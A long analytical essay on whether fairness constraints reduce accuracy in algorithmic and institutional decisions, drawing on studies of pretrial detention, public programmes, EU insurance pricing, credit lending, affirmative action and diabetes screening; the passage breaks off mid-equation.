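Let D be the set of all decision rules an institution could adopt, F the smaller set of rules that satisfy the constraint, and U(d) the measured benefit of rule d. Every rule in F is also in D, so

max U(d) over F ≤ max U(d) over D.

Someone who must choose from a shorter list cannot end up with a better best option.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out what this means for pretrial release. They measure the benefit of a detention rule as

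U(d) = E[d(X) × (p(X) − c)].

Here d(X) is 1 if the court detains a person with features X and 0 if it releases them, p(X) is the probability that the person would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. If c is 0.2, detaining a person with a 25% risk adds 0.05 to the total, and detaining a person with a 15% risk subtracts 0.05. The best unconstrained rule therefore detains everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else.

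Suppose the court must also detain the same share of each racial group, or the same share of those in each group who would not commit a violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule still uses risk thresholds, but generally a different one for each group. The court might detain white defendants with a risk above 10% and Black defendants with a risk above 20%, which would hold people to different standards because of their race.

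The size of the loss depends on the scores of applicants near the threshold. In the scholarship town, the applicants who lose awards are 30 percentage points more likely to graduate than those who replace them. Real scores are usually spread more evenly. Suppose each group had ten applicants for every percentage point of score near the threshold. To move 50 awards, the college would raise the threshold for group A by five points and lower it for group B by five. The applicants who lost awards would have scores five points higher, on average, than those who gained them, and the college would lose 2.5 graduates. If it moved 25 awards, it would lose about 0.6. Halving the number of awards moved reduces the loss by three-quarters because the first applicants to change places have almost identical scores.

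### When the cost is zero

Sometimes the best rule already satisfies the constraint. If the college promised each group at least 150 scholarships, it could keep selecting by grades, because group B already gets 200. But the best rule rarely produces exact equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that two groups with the same average risk can still have different shares of very risky people, so a single threshold would detain a larger share of one group.

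An institution may also have several equally good rules to choose from. If the college had only 400 scholarships, it could give them all to applicants with high grades. A random draw among the 500 such applicants would give about 240 scholarships to group A and 160 to group B, and 280 of the recipients would graduate. Choosing 200 of these applicants from each group would give the groups equal numbers of scholarships and still produce 280 graduates.

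*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) draws on research by Emily Black and others showing that developers can almost always find several trained models with about the same accuracy. These models make different mistakes, so some treat a disadvantaged group better than others do. Few institutions start with the best possible model, so a developer who searches again with fairness in mind may find one that is both fairer and more accurate. This is consistent with the inequality above, because the original model was not the optimum.

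The measured benefit may differ from the real one. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other, the records will show rates of 30% and 20%. A court that detained equal shares of both groups would seem less accurate when compared with these records, but its decisions might match actual reoffending better. The hospitals that predicted medical costs had a similar problem, because the patients with the highest costs were not always the sickest.

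### Pretrial release in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the losses from imposing three constraints, using ProPublica's Florida data on COMPAS. They kept 3,377 Black and white defendants and recorded whether police arrested each one for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own model, without race as an input, because COMPAS gives only whole-number scores and its developers had not designed it for Broward County. The new model was slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.73 for COMPAS.

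In each simulation the court detained 30% of defendants, about the share with a medium or high COMPAS score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used 70% of the data to find the thresholds that met each constraint with the smallest increase in violent crime, then tested those thresholds on the rest. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Constraint | Detained defendants with relatively low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
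|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Relatively low risk" describes people whom the court would have released if it had considered only safety. Because the number of detentions was fixed, detaining one of them meant releasing someone more dangerous. If the court had applied equal detention rates to all 3,377 defendants, it would have detained about 170 people for the sake of equality and released the same number of riskier ones.

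Ignoring the constraints also had drawbacks. With a single threshold, the court detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates show that a constraint can do serious harm, but they compare it with the best possible rule, not with the decisions Broward County's judges actually made, so they don't show that violent crime would have risen above its real level. The 9% refers only to violent crime by released defendants, not to all violent crime in the county. Crime was measured by arrests, so any racial bias in policing would distort the estimate.

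Researchers still use the Broward data, usually to measure the accuracy of algorithms rather than to study crime. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, infer people's likely group from other variables and remove the part of each input that the inferred group predicts. They report much smaller gaps between groups and only a modest loss of accuracy on several standard datasets, including COMPAS. Bao, Zhou and colleagues caution in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers often use such data to show that their algorithms perform well without considering the complexities of criminal justice. A small loss of accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of what a real court would lose by adopting a constraint.

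### Public programmes with few places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested a constraint in four settings, three of which came from their own work with governments. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose had too few inspectors to visit all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help students likely to drop out, and the test covered the 10,000 at highest risk among roughly 300,000 in one region. The fourth setting was a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 projects unlikely to reach their funding goal on DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for their classrooms, and it used the site's public data.

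In each setting, Rodolfa and colleagues required the programme to reach the same share of those who needed help in each group. The scholarship college would meet this condition if it passed over the same share of future graduates in groups A and B. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group using data from one period, then checked the results in a later period.

Without the constraint, the Kansas model reached white people in need at a 50% higher rate than other people in need, and the gap between groups of students in El Salvador was even larger. The constraint greatly reduced these disparities. In all four settings, it changed the share of selected people or places that really needed help by at most one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

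This is good evidence that the cost can be small, although a statistically insignificant result does not prove that it is zero. A difference of one percentage point would also mean 100 fewer struggling students among the 10,000 the ministry selected. Researchers chose the four settings for convenience, so we cannot infer from them what cost is typical.

The results from Florida and from these programmes differ less than they appear to, partly because the studies used different units. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted crimes by people the court released and reported the rise as a percentage. Rodolfa and colleagues counted correct selections and reported the change in percentage points. In the scholarship town, the same 15 graduates appear as a 10% rise by the first method and a three-point fall by the second. The constraints also differed. In Florida, the constraint that raised crime most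 required equal detention rates regardless of what people would go on to do, while the programmes only had to treat people in need equally.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two further reasons why the constraint might reduce accuracy more elsewhere. When a programme has very few places, most people just above and just below the threshold may need help, so swapping some of them does little harm. A programme that selects more people has to go further down the ranking, where it may need larger adjustments. The model might also predict much less accurately for one group, so that the programme has to select many people who do not need help to reach enough who do. They did not test these explanations directly. When they varied the number of places in the Kansas programme, the constraint barely reduced accuracy at any size they tried, which gives little support to the idea that the loss was small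 because places were scarce.

### Insurance prices in the European Union

The European Union's ban on sex-based insurance prices provides evidence from a constraint that companies had to obey. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women in the sale of goods and services, but let member states exempt insurance if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) reports that every member state used the exemption for life insurance and pensions, and almost all used it for other products such as car insurance.

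A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exemption, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* (2011) recounts. In March 2011 the EU's highest court agreed that an exemption with no time limit was incompatible with equal treatment, and declared it invalid after a transitional period ending on 21 December 2012 (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2011)). The court's adviser had argued before the ruling that purely financial considerations, such as the risk of higher premiums, could not justify discrimination by sex (Kokott (2010), *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*). She therefore treated equal treatment as a constraint, which no rise in premiums could outweigh.

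A ban like this mainly moves money between customers. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female drivers, and the men cost it €900 a year each and the women €700. If it must charge everyone the same, each woman pays €100 more and each man €100 less, but the total cost of accidents is unchanged. Society loses something only if people change their behaviour. If half the women gave up their insurance, the average cost of the remaining customers would rise from €800 to €833, and the insurer would have to raise its price. Drivers cannot easily give up their insurance because European law requires liability cover, but people can more easily do without life insurance or a private pension.

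Before the ban took effect, a study for the German insurance association predicted that young women's car premiums would rise by 11%, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. The industry opposed the ban, and the predicted rise would be more a transfer to other drivers than a loss to everyone.

Prices also depend on how insurers use their remaining data. Young men have more accidents than young women, and the two groups tend to drive cars with different engines. If an insurer only removes sex from its formula, engine power can become a proxy for it. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016) separated this proxy effect from the legitimate effect of variables such as engine power in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, and concluded that the proxy effect was likely to influence prices for young and old drivers.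 Some customers may therefore have borne less of the cost than one would estimate from a simple average, but only because the ban was less effective for them.

The ban had mixed effects on cover. In Germany, women had been less likely than men to switch from public to private health insurance. After the ban, this difference disappeared in some groups of workers but did not change significantly among civil servants. In one type of German pension contract, both men and women bought fewer guarantees, although economists had expected them to respond in opposite ways. These findings do not give a single figure for the cost of the ban, but they show that the feared loss of customers did not happen everywhere and that a ban can bring new customers into a market.

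### How lenders search for less discriminatory models

American lenders have weighed accuracy against equality for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models.

Lenders usually begin with the variables. A former regulator described three lists: green for variables clearly connected with creditworthiness, yellow for those that need further analysis, and red for those that are forbidden. Lenders then check the riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, for different results by race and sex. If they find a large disparity, they look for a "less discriminatory" model that performs about as well.

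Most interviewees said their firms searched for fairer models by removing one variable at a time and retraining. Several considered this method outdated, and one engineer said it no longer works. As with deleting race, other variables can act as proxies for the one removed. A few firms searched much more widely, training thousands of models with different settings and picking the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best.

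These searches reverse DeDeo's order of priorities. DeDeo would fix the degree of equality and accept whatever loss of efficiency follows. A lender with a 2% tolerance fixes the loss of efficiency and accepts whatever inequality remains:

minimise disparity, subject to performance ≥ 98% of the best.

The scholarship college could lose at most seven graduates under this rule. Each award it moves from group A to group B reduces the number of graduates by 0.3, so it could move 23 awards, leaving 277 for group A and 223 for group B. With a 1% tolerance, the split would be 289 and 211. Giving both groups the same number of awards would require a tolerance of about 4.3%.

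Many firms accepted much less than 2%. A former regulator said that several were "0 change" firms, which rejected any alternative that performed worse than the original. One outside specialist complained that model builders would treat a difference of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. In most firms, business managers made the final decision and could reject a fairer model if they thought it was not worth the cost. A lawyer at one bank did not believe that regulators expected lenders to make unprofitable decisions.

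Another specialist noted that models become less accurate over time as borrowers and the economy change, and that some firms let performance fall by 2.5–5% before retraining. The specialist asked why a loss of that size is tolerable in that case but not when it would reduce a racial disparity. A lender could answer that the two losses add up, since a model that starts out less accurate will also deteriorate, but this does not justify refusing losses thousands of times smaller than those it already tolerates.

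The interviews are good evidence of how little lenders are willing to pay for greater equality, but not of what it would cost them. A firm that tries only a few deletions may conclude that fairness is expensive because it has not looked for a cheaper model. Some firms also keep data on race away from the people who build models, for fear of breaking the law against direct discrimination. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the test results that showed what was wrong. Such rules can make the search less effective and raise the apparent cost.

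Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favourably. They also finished the interviews before the CFPB removed its effects test. Interviewees said regulators' examinations were the main reason for this work, so lenders may now tolerate even smaller losses.

### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Cofone argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In his view, a trade-off exists only if three conditions hold:

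- The definition of fairness does not itself include accuracy.
- The recorded outcome closely tracks what the institution really wants to know.
- The recorded outcome is not biased.

His case against the first kind of trade-off is the weakest. He says that standards such as equal error rates already require accuracy, so meeting them cannot reduce it. But a system can meet these standards by being equally inaccurate for every group. The college's lottery meets the standard perfectly, yet it produces 75 fewer graduates than selection by grades. In Florida, equalizing false positive rates was also estimated to increase violent crime by 7%.

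If an employer's records are only loosely related to who will be a good employee, a model that predicts those records less accurately may do no real harm. But imperfect records can still contain useful information, and a constraint may make an institution ignore some of it.

Bias in the recorded outcome is the most serious challenge to the usual estimates. Cofone cites a review of studies that found police consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. If so, a model that predicts arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to white defendants', and some of the apparent cost of fairness in Florida may not be real. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) reanalysed the COMPAS data using causal inference. They concluded that the tool made racial bias in the data worse, and that a fairness constraint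 need not reduce accuracy in predicting actual reoffending.

However, a constraint corrects a biased record only if it is about the right size. Imagine again that police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other, but that the true reoffending rates are 40% and 30%. The recorded rates will be 30% and 15%, a gap of 15 points when the real one is 10. A court that detained equal shares of both groups would overcorrect, because it would ignore the real gap as well as the exaggeration. Cofone acknowledges that a constraint can correct too much or too little. Nobody has a complete record of who reoffends, so neither the 9% estimate nor the claim that the true cost is zero can be checked directly.

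It is therefore a myth that every increase in fairness reduces accuracy, but some increases do. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), who are more sceptical about regulators' promises, accept that some systems can improve on one goal without harming others, but think this is possible only up to a point. The lenders' searches fit this description. A firm that has never looked for a fairer model may find one without losing accuracy, but it can't expect to repeat this until all disparities have gone.

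### Whether less accuracy means more fairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, approach the dispute from another direction. They consider a score for a yes-or-no outcome that is calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = (average squared error) × [Pr(A | Y = 1) − Pr(A | Y = 0)].

Imbalance measures how far the two groups' average scores differ among people with the same true outcome. Miscalibration measures how far the groups' outcome rates differ among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums that count differences more heavily where both groups are well represented. The expression in square brackets is the difference between group A's share of the people who show the outcome and its share of those who do not. That difference depends on the population, so a developer can reduce the total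 only by making the score more accurate.

In the scholarship town, group A makes up 52.7% of future graduates and 46.7% of the other applicants, a difference of about 0.061. Scores based on grades have an average squared error of 0.225, so the total unfairness, imbalance plus miscalibration, is 0.0136. All of it is imbalance, because these scores are calibrated in both groups. Giving everyone a score of 55% would remove the imbalance, but the squared error would rise to 0.2475 and the total unfairness to 0.0150, all of it miscalibration.

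Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. Standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and total unfairness rose as accuracy fell. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as competing goals in predictions of this type.

This conclusion depends on adding the two kinds of unfairness together. Someone who thinks imbalance is much worse than miscalibration could reasonably accept a larger total to reduce imbalance. The sum can also hide problems, because unfairness towards one group cancels out unfairness towards the other. The equation is a reason not to make a score less accurate in the hope of making it fairer in every respect, but it does not show that equal awards are self-defeating, because it does not include equal selection rates.

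### What a cost figure can settle

An institution that would never abandon its commitment still has reason to measure the cost, because it can often meet that commitment in several ways. The college can equalise awards by choosing the best applicants from each group or by holding a lottery, and its commitment does not require the more wasteful method.

Cost estimates can also test an agency's claim that it cannot afford to reach both groups equally. The agency should have to explain why its situation differs from those that Rodolfa and colleagues studied. But before it relies on any such estimate, it should check how the researchers obtained it. The Florida figures assume that judges would detain exactly the people a rule selected. Narayanan argues that, in practice, an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people.

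Even a precise estimate does not show whether 15 graduates are too many to lose. That depends on how much equality between the groups matters, which the college cannot learn from its records of grades and graduation. A college that accepts a low estimated loss because it gives equality some weight should reconsider if the estimate rises. For a college that treats equality as a constraint, the estimate affects only how it carries out that commitment. The European court took roughly this second approach to insurance. It required insurers to stop charging men and women differently despite the expense, but gave them almost 22 months to prepare.

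## The cost over the long run

DeDeo writes that trading short-term gain for "more sacred values" has sometimes led to long-term prosperity, "for reasons still poorly understood". He names no period and cites no study. The claim would also be hard to test, because a society that grew rich after making such a trade may owe its wealth to something else. The prosperity may also have come first, since rich societies can afford more inefficiency.

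It is easier to examine whether a particular commitment leads to gains that later make up for its losses. For example, people may invest more in their skills once they expect a fair return, institutions may discover that they were wrong about applicants they used to refuse, and people may end up in work that makes better use of their talents.

In the scholarship town, the college loses 15 graduates a year by giving both groups equal awards, because only 200 applicants from group B have high grades. If that number rose to 250, the college could fill every award in both groups with such applicants, and the loss would disappear. But the college would never make up for the graduates it had already lost, because 350 is the most it can expect from 500 scholarships when it knows only grades. The town would benefit instead, with about 15 more applicants graduating each year. An institution that accepts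 worse results to keep a commitment may therefore see little of the later benefit.

### How beliefs about a group confirm themselves

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modeled the first process. In the model, workers belong to one of two equally able groups, B or W.

1. Each worker decides whether to pay for training, which qualifies them for a better job. The cost varies from worker to worker, in the same way in both groups.
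2. An employer sees a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained.
3. The employer promotes the worker if the chance that they are qualified is high enough.

Let π be the share of a group that employers believe is qualified. The higher π is, the lower the test standard s(π) they set for that group. Training pays off for a worker by making it less likely that they will fall below the standard. The belief confirms itself if

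π = G(ω × [F_u(s(π)) − F_q(s(π))]).

Here ω is the value of the better job to a worker, F_u and F_q are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker fall below the standard, and G(c) is the share of workers who can train for c or less. This equation can have several solutions. Employers can therefore hold different beliefs about two equally able groups and be right about both.

The following figures fit one of Coate and Loury's examples. Workers' training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and the better job is worth $7,000 to a worker. An employer gains $2,000 by promoting a qualified worker and loses $3,000 by promoting an unqualified one. On the test, 70% of qualified workers pass and 30% get an unclear result, while 80% of unqualified workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. With these numbers, it pays to promote people with unclear results only if at least half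 of their group is qualified.

Suppose employers think well of group W and promote its members unless they fail. A trained member is then certain of promotion, and an untrained one has a 20% chance. Training raises the chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, which is worth $5,600, so 56% of the group trains. If employers think badly of group B, they promote only those who pass. Training then raises the chance by 70 points, which is worth $4,900, so 49% of the group trains. More than half of group W trains and less than half of group B does, so employers' experience supports both beliefs. An employer who understood this could not change it alone, because workers train before they know who will employ them.

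### When a hiring requirement breaks the cycle

A government could order employers to treat workers with the same test results alike. Both groups would then have the same reason to train, and the difference between them would disappear. But regulators rarely see everything an employer saw. Coate and Loury therefore study a rule that regulators can check, one that requires employers to promote the same share of each group.

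Suppose group B makes up 5% of workers. Promoting one more of them narrows the gap in promotion rates as much as holding back 19 members of group W. Employers therefore leave group W's standard alone and promote everyone in group B with an unclear result, along with some who failed. This gives members of group B a chance of promotion without training, so the share who train falls from 49% to 44%, and employers then promote about one in five of its members who fail. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising. Employers now have more reason to think badly of group B, and if the government lifts the rule, they will go back to refusing its members with unclear results.

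A small change in the figures reverses the outcome.

| | Rule backfires | Rule works |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better job to a worker | $7,000 | $6,000 |
| Employer's gain from promoting a qualified worker | $2,000 | $2,700 |
| Group W members who train | 56% | 48% |
| Group B members who train, before the rule | 49% | 42% |
| Group B members who train, under the rule | 44% | 48% |

In the right-hand column, the groups become equally qualified. The government can then lift the rule, and employers will have no reason to return to their old standards.

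The average worker's training costs $5,000. Under the most favourable standard, training is worth $5,600 in the left-hand column and $4,800 in the right-hand one. By Coate and Loury's rule of thumb, the requirement will end the stereotype if the average worker would find training a poor investment even with the strongest incentives, or if the test reveals little. This is because few people fail when most train, so to close a given gap employers have to promote a larger share of those who fail, which discourages training more.

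Coate and Loury think it is generally safer to pay members of the disadvantaged group a bonus for reaching the better job, because the bonus increases the return to training whatever standard employers set. But no bonus will persuade people to train for a job they cannot get, so if employers never promote anyone from the group, requiring them to do so may be the only way to start.

In the model, the scholarship college's switch to equal awards gives students slightly less reason to work for high grades. High grades now raise an applicant's chance of an award by 83 percentage points instead of 100 in both groups, because one in six of group A's applicants with high grades miss out and one in six of group B's with lower grades win. The rule had no stereotype to break, because the college already treated applicants with equal grades alike. It would do more good at a college that had been selecting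 by address, where grades previously made no difference to anyone's chances.

### Lending and later credit scores

A commitment can also change people's circumstances directly. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans affect borrowers' credit scores. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score.

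In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises borrowers' scores on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank profits only from people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It refuses people whose chance is between two-thirds and 80%, even though a loan would have raised their scores on average.

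In an invented group, 30% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 75% chance, and the rest have a one-in-three chance. The bank lends to the safest people first.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 30% (the most profitable share) | +15.75 |
| 50% | +19.5 |
| 55% | +15.75 |
| 76% | 0 |
| 90% | −10.5 |

Equal selection rates can produce any of the outcomes in this table. If the rule leads the bank to lend to between 30% and 55% of the group, the group's average score rises more than it would have under a bank that only sought profit. Between 55% and 76%, the average still rises, but by less. At 76% it stays the same, and beyond that it falls. The result depends partly on the other group's size and lending rate. If that group is much larger and the bank wants to lend to 90% of it, equal rates will bring the smaller group's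 rate close to 90% too.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank was so cautious that equal selection rates did not expand lending to Black borrowers enough to lower their average score. Lending to the same share of those who would repay in each group did not lower scores in either case, although the theory shows that it can.

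The simulation used real scores, but Liu and colleagues chose the gains and penalties themselves. Their model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, and it follows only one round of lending. The simulation is therefore good evidence that equal rates can backfire, but weaker evidence about how often they would. Liu and colleagues also show that equal rates are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's scores, because it would otherwise lend that group too little.

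A bank could instead target the later outcome directly. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the invented group, the bank would lend to 50% if the limit allowed it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) makes the later effect a constraint and aims to train the most accurate model that satisfies it. Both approaches need a reliable forecast of how a decision will affect people.

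### Learning about people an institution used to refuse

A lender that refuses a whole class of applicants never finds out how many would have repaid. Suppose it needs 70% of them to repay to break even and believes that only 60% would, when the true figure is 75%. If a commitment requires it to grant 400 of these loans and 300 borrowers repay, it can estimate the repayment rate to within about four percentage points and will want to keep lending. If the true figure is 60%, the lender learns that too, but it keeps losing money on the loans it is committed to making.

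The closest evidence comes from American employers. In 1965, President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 required firms with federal contracts to take affirmative action. Larger contractors had to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of qualified local workers. Firms often gain and lose contracts, and in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used this turnover to study what happened when the obligation started and stopped. He compared contractors' workplaces with those of firms that never held a contract, using annual staffing reports from 1978 to 2004. His main sample included 36,030 workplaces whose firms became contractors and later stopped.

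The Black share of staff at these workplaces averaged about 14% and showed no unusual trend before their first contract. Within five years of that contract, the share had risen by about 0.8 percentage points more than it otherwise would have. In the five years after the firms stopped being contractors, it rose by about another 0.8 points. An employer that had hired Black workers only to satisfy the government would have had no reason to continue.

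The increase was just as persistent among firms that never won another contract as among those that did, which suggests that firms were not simply preparing to win contracts again. Better-trained workers are also an unlikely explanation, since a rule that applied to some employers and not to others nearby would hardly change the return to training across a whole labour market.

Miller argues that the obligation led firms to improve how they assess applicants, for instance by hiring personnel specialists, developing job tests or building relationships with schools. Once a firm has paid for these improvements, it has good reason to keep using them. Carmody notes in a summary of the study that large employers spend more time on screening and have a higher Black share of staff. That fits Miller's explanation but is far from proving it. Miller could not rule out that employers had simply revised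 their beliefs, or that Black workers preferred workplaces that already employed other Black people.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) reports a similar comparison using census data for 2000–2014 and finds that winning a federal contract had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Miller's result may therefore describe an earlier period, when employers had more to learn or took the obligation more seriously. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

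### Talent and economic growth

In 1952, Sandra Day O'Connor graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School, and the only job she could get was as a legal secretary. She later became a Supreme Court justice. In 1960, white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers, and by 2010 they made up 62%. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much the economy gained from such changes.

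In the model used by Hsieh and colleagues, people choose the occupation that suits them best, but women and Black men face two kinds of barrier. Discrimination at work acts like a tax on their wages, and unequal schooling and upbringing make it more expensive for them to acquire skills. The researchers assume that the distribution of inborn talent in these groups, relative to white men, did not change over the period. They then infer the size of the barriers from census data on jobs and wages, and calculate how the economy would have grown if the barriers had stayed at their 1960 level.

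In the main estimate, falling barriers account for 41.5% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Lower barriers to acquiring skills would have produced 36% of the growth by themselves, and less discrimination at work only 7.7%. Most of the effect came from white women, mainly because there are so many of them. Part of the effect reflects women moving from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. When the estimate includes the value of work at home, falling barriers account for about a third of the growth.

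The figure depends heavily on the model. Other versions of the model in the 2019 paper give between 20% and 40%, and the 2013 working paper of *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* put the share at 15–20% of growth in output per worker. Even 15% of the growth over 50 years is a very large gain.

This is the best support for DeDeo's claim about prosperity, but it is indirect. Hsieh and colleagues measure the effect of falling barriers, whatever made them fall. Civil rights law, contraception and changing views about women's work may all have contributed. They also don't show that anyone gave up short-term gain, since an employer who stopped turning away the best lawyer profited immediately.

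The estimates also suggest that commitments about education could matter more than commitments about hiring or lending. But moving a scholarship from a student with a 70% chance of graduating to one with a 40% chance allocates talent better only if the second student's lower grades conceal ability that the college could still develop.

### From human hiring to automated decisions

None of these studies followed a working automated system under a constraint. Coate and Loury's paper is theoretical, Liu and colleagues ran a simulation, and the other evidence concerns human employers or the whole economy. How well the findings apply to such a system depends on the process.

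Rejected applicants who cannot tell even roughly what a hiring system selects for have little reason to train for the job. An opaque system may therefore weaken the incentives in Coate and Loury's model, whatever share of each group the system selects. But if many employers buy the same system, changing it could alter incentives across a labour market, which no single employer could do when Coate and Loury wrote in 1993.

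Automation may also make the simpler remedy that Coate and Loury set aside workable. Software can store every input and score, so a regulator could check whether people with the same test results received the same treatment. But when a model uses hundreds of inputs, two applicants hardly ever match on all of them.

Learning could be faster with software than with personnel departments, because a lender can retrain its model as soon as newly accepted borrowers repay or default. But if the lender only lowers the threshold for one group and keeps the old model, it bears the cost of the constraint and learns nothing. Miller's employers also had more freedom than an institution that must select groups at equal rates, because they only had to make an effort and could look for the cheapest way to find good candidates.

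### Whether a commitment that pays is still a constraint

If equal awards did pay for themselves after ten years, a critic could say that the college had merely taken a longer view of efficiency than its rivals and had never put ethics first.

In 1785, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He may do this because it is right or because it is good for business, and his customers cannot tell which. His reason would become clear if he could cheat a child without losing trade. Similarly, the college's equal awards are an investment if it would drop them on learning that they would never benefit it. If it would keep them anyway, it is acting under an ethical constraint, and the later gain is a welcome consequence.

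DeDeo's wording fits the first description. He says that justice and flourishing "are not necessarily incompatible", which answers people who fear that fairness will ruin them but does not make prosperity the reason to be fair. Anyone who defended fairness because it brings prosperity would have to give it up wherever it backfires, as it does for the workers in Coate and Loury's first example and for some borrowers in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

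The two attitudes can lead to the same conduct for a long time. Some gains arise only if people trust a rule to last. A student will not spend three years preparing for a scholarship that the college may cancel after one bad year. A college interested only in efficiency may therefore have reason to promise to keep the scholarship, and to honor that promise after a year of poor figures. It would still reconsider if the long-run forecast changed.

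A constraint can also be based on concern for the future without becoming a calculation of efficiency. A bank could rule out any lending it expects to lower a disadvantaged group's average credit score, however much profit it gives up. The bank would need forecasts to follow this rule, and in Liu and colleagues' model the rule would sometimes require it to reject equal selection rates.

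## Whether fixed constraints harm the people they protect

A bank that refuses to lower a disadvantaged group's average credit score judges its lending by what happens to borrowers. It drops equal selection rates if they harm those borrowers. Some researchers think every institution should choose its rules by their outcomes. Philosophers call the general view consequentialism, which holds that only the outcomes of a decision matter morally and that everyone's outcomes count.

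Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, describe an ethical constraint as a limit on which policies are permitted. The constraint rules out some policies before anyone compares their outcomes. A consequentialist will ask why a policy should be ruled out if it would have been better for the people the constraint is supposed to protect.

In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Alex Chohlas-Wood, Madison Coots, Sharad Goel and Julian Nyarko argue that bans on using protected characteristics often harm members of disadvantaged groups, as do requirements for equal selection rates or equal error rates. They argue that these constraints sometimes leave every group worse off.

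### Screening for diabetes

About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes. People who find out early can limit the damage, but screening costs money and perhaps a day's wages. Medical research suggests that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%.

Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors fitted two models to a national health survey of about 18,000 adults. One predicts diabetes from age and body mass index (BMI), and the other also uses race and ethnicity. The race-blind model underestimates the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates that of white patients. It gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, too low for screening, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It gives a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, when the true figure is 1.3%. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian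 patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be screened when the expected benefit did not justify it.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, gave a race-blind model ten more variables for each patient, including family history, waist size and income, but the errors persisted.

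The other two constraints cause trouble even when the model uses race and predicts accurately.

| Rule | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients | Result for white and Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.5% | 1.5% | 76% and 93% get screening |
| Equal screening rates | About 1% | About 2.5% | 85% and 85% get screening |
| Equal shares of diabetes cases missed | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% and 0.7% of cases missed |

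Under either equal-rate rule, doctors would screen white patients who are unlikely to benefit and turn away Asian patients who probably would.

### Why one threshold is best for a given goal

Suppose a screening costs one unit, counting money and inconvenience together, and detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 units. Screening someone with risk p then has an expected net benefit of

70p − 1,

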